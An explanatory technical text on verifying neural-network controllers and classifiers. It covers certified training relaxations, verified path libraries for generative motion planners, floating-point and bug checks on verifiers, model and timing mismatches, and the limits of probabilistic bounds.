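Training image classifiers with the tightest bounds available often gives worse results than training with looser ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network with several relaxations to recognise handwritten digits, then measured the share of images for which they could prove that small changes wouldn't affect the answer. Training with interval arithmetic gave 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for zonotopes.

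Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images as the best weights for the other. But those weights are hard to find by gradient descent, because the tighter bounds can jump or vary erratically as the weights change.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate the problem with the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to train. CROWN's lower bound on the output depends on w:

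- If w is between 0 and 1, CROWN gives the lower line slope 1, and the bound is w.
- If w is 0 or less, the slope is 0, and the bound is 1.

Suppose training minimizes this bound by gradient descent, starting from w = 0.3. The gradient is positive, so training reduces w and the bound falls towards 0. If a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps to 1, which the gradient at positive w does not indicate. Interval arithmetic gives the bound ReLU(w − 1) + 1, which has no jumps.

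Their remedy is to average the training loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. On one image classifier, this raised the certified share from 90.0% to 91.9% with CROWN's relaxation, slightly above the 91.2% for ordinary training with intervals. The jumps remain if the random changes are too small, but changes that are too large also smooth away the good solutions.

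Intervals are still the usual choice for training, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they are at the core of all recent leading methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that verifiers based on branch and bound tend to use tighter methods. So the best relaxation for training a network may not be the best for verifying it. However, this evidence comes from image classifiers, while set-based reinforcement learning got its results by using zonotopes to train small controllers, so the ranking may not hold for controllers.

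### Planners too large to bound

Some robots plan their paths with generative models that have millions of parameters. Retraining won't make networks of this size small enough for current control-loop verifiers. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* instead verifies a small controller that follows the planner's paths:

1. Sample a path from the planner and keep it fixed.
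2. Use a tracking controller with at most 100 neurons, whose inputs are the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path. The same controller works for different paths.
3. Compute the reachable sets for every starting state in a region and every disturbance up to a limit.
4. Store the path if these sets avoid the obstacles and end inside the goal.

When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar stored path. The large network can influence which path the robot takes, but every path the robot can take already has a proof.

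The table shows how often a simulated quadcopter was safe with two kinds of planner.

| Planner | Planner's path, no correction | Planner's path, tracking controller | Verified path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |

The last column follows from the proof and applies to the model and the chosen region of starting states. When a wheeled robot tracked whatever path a vision-language model proposed, it was safe in only 16% of 50 trials.

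The stored paths must be varied enough to match what the planner would do. If each sample has probability p of being close enough to the proposed path and safe to follow, ln(1/a)/p samples give a probability of at least 1 − a that the library contains a good match. With p = 0.05 and a = 0.05, that is about 60 samples. If the match is poor, the robot is still safe but may behave differently from the planner.

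The calculations took one to two minutes for the simpler quadcopter and 36 minutes for a version with 12 state variables. Checking stored sets against new obstacle positions took about 0.12 seconds in one test. But the method doesn't prove anything about the planner, and it can't help when no stored path is safe.

### Rounding errors and bugs

A "proved" verdict also needs checking. Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

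Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier unsound in practice. They efficiently found inputs that violated robustness properties an exact verifier had certified. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can fail to account for rounding in the deployed system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the main problems. A proof for a network in double precision may not hold on a chip that uses single precision or adds the numbers in a different order.

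One safeguard against rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Azkaban* (2026) develops interval operations that stay sound in this way for cryptographic proofs, where the arithmetic is less precise and rounding errors are larger. If the tool doesn't round this way, the engineer can check how far the proven bound is from the limit. A margin of only a billionth isn't reliable for a network that runs in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. It also helps to run the deployed network on its own hardware at the states where the bound is closest to the limit.

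Bugs in the verifier call for different tests:

- Check that every simulated trajectory stays inside the computed sets. One that leaves them by more than the simulation's numerical error shows that something is wrong.
- Tighten the limit until a known simulation breaks it, and run the verifier again. If it still reports "proved", it has a bug.
- Repeat the proof with a tool that shares as little code as possible with the first.

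People can also make mistakes when they report results. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP report, the table lists immrax's result for the rotating body as a violation, but the text says immrax verified the property. Such conflicts are a reason to check the tool's original output.

A positive result may be weaker than it looks. If someone accidentally enters a lower limit above the upper one, the starting region is empty and every property holds. A policy that never moves may also satisfy a safety rule. A user can check for both problems by picking a state from the region the verifier actually used, running the policy from it, and seeing whether the policy performs its task.

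### A model that differs from the real system

A proof covers only the behaviour that the model allows. In the ARCH-COMP version of VerticalCAS, the pilot is modelled as either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the worst one. For the same policy and starting states, with the aircraft's initial vertical speed at −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the property with the middle acceleration and find a violation with the worst one.

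The gap can be larger when the model is itself an approximation learned from data. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) compute certified sets for a simplified version of a simulated running robot and its controller. They state that the guarantees apply to this simplified version, and they test its connection to the original simulator only by experiment.

Engineers can check a positive result by recording real trajectories and comparing them with the computed sets. In the hardware tests in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, a wheeled robot stayed inside its computed sets. If a real trajectory leaves the sets, the model is missing something, and the engineer has to correct it or allow for larger disturbances and then repeat the proof. Wendl and colleagues point to reachset conformance, a family of methods that look for a model whose reachable sets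 contain all the recorded measurements. Such a model is consistent with past data, but measurements from a new situation could still fall outside its sets.

### A controller that acts at intervals

Timing is easy to model incorrectly. Suppose the state x changes at the rate u, and the policy is u = −30x. If the policy updates its action continuously, x shrinks quickly to zero. If it acts every 0.1 seconds and holds the action in between, each period changes x to x − 3x = −2x, so the state doubles in size and changes sign. A proof that the continuous version is stable would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to a real controller that acts every 0.1 seconds.

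The 2026 ARCH-COMP results include a disagreement of this kind. A policy has to bring a pendulum's angle below 1 within half a second and keep it between 0 and 1 for the next half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a policy that acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which assumes the policy acts continuously, found a violation from a corner of the starting set. Here the continuous assumption made a safe system look unsafe, but the example above shows that it can also make an unsafe system look safe.

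To check for this, the engineer should find out whether the verifier holds each action constant for the correct period, and simulate the system with its real timing, including any delay between reading the state and applying the action.

### Bounds that hold only with some probability

Some methods estimate bounds from samples and guarantee them only with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, for example, gives a bound that holds for a new case with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the bound may fail in up to one case in 20. Such a bound can be useful when a full proof is impossible, but it doesn't rule out a violation. The quadcopter that was safe in more than 99.999% of a million simulations still collided in seven of them.

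Many of these bounds use conformal prediction, which sets a limit based on the errors in test cases. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the test cases, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* notes that control loops often break this assumption, because each action affects the states that follow.

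Before relying on a probabilistic bound, an engineer should check which cases the probability refers to and whether it covers a single step or a whole run. If a bound holds with probability 0.99 at each step and failures are independent, it holds for all 100 steps of a run with probability of only about 0.37.
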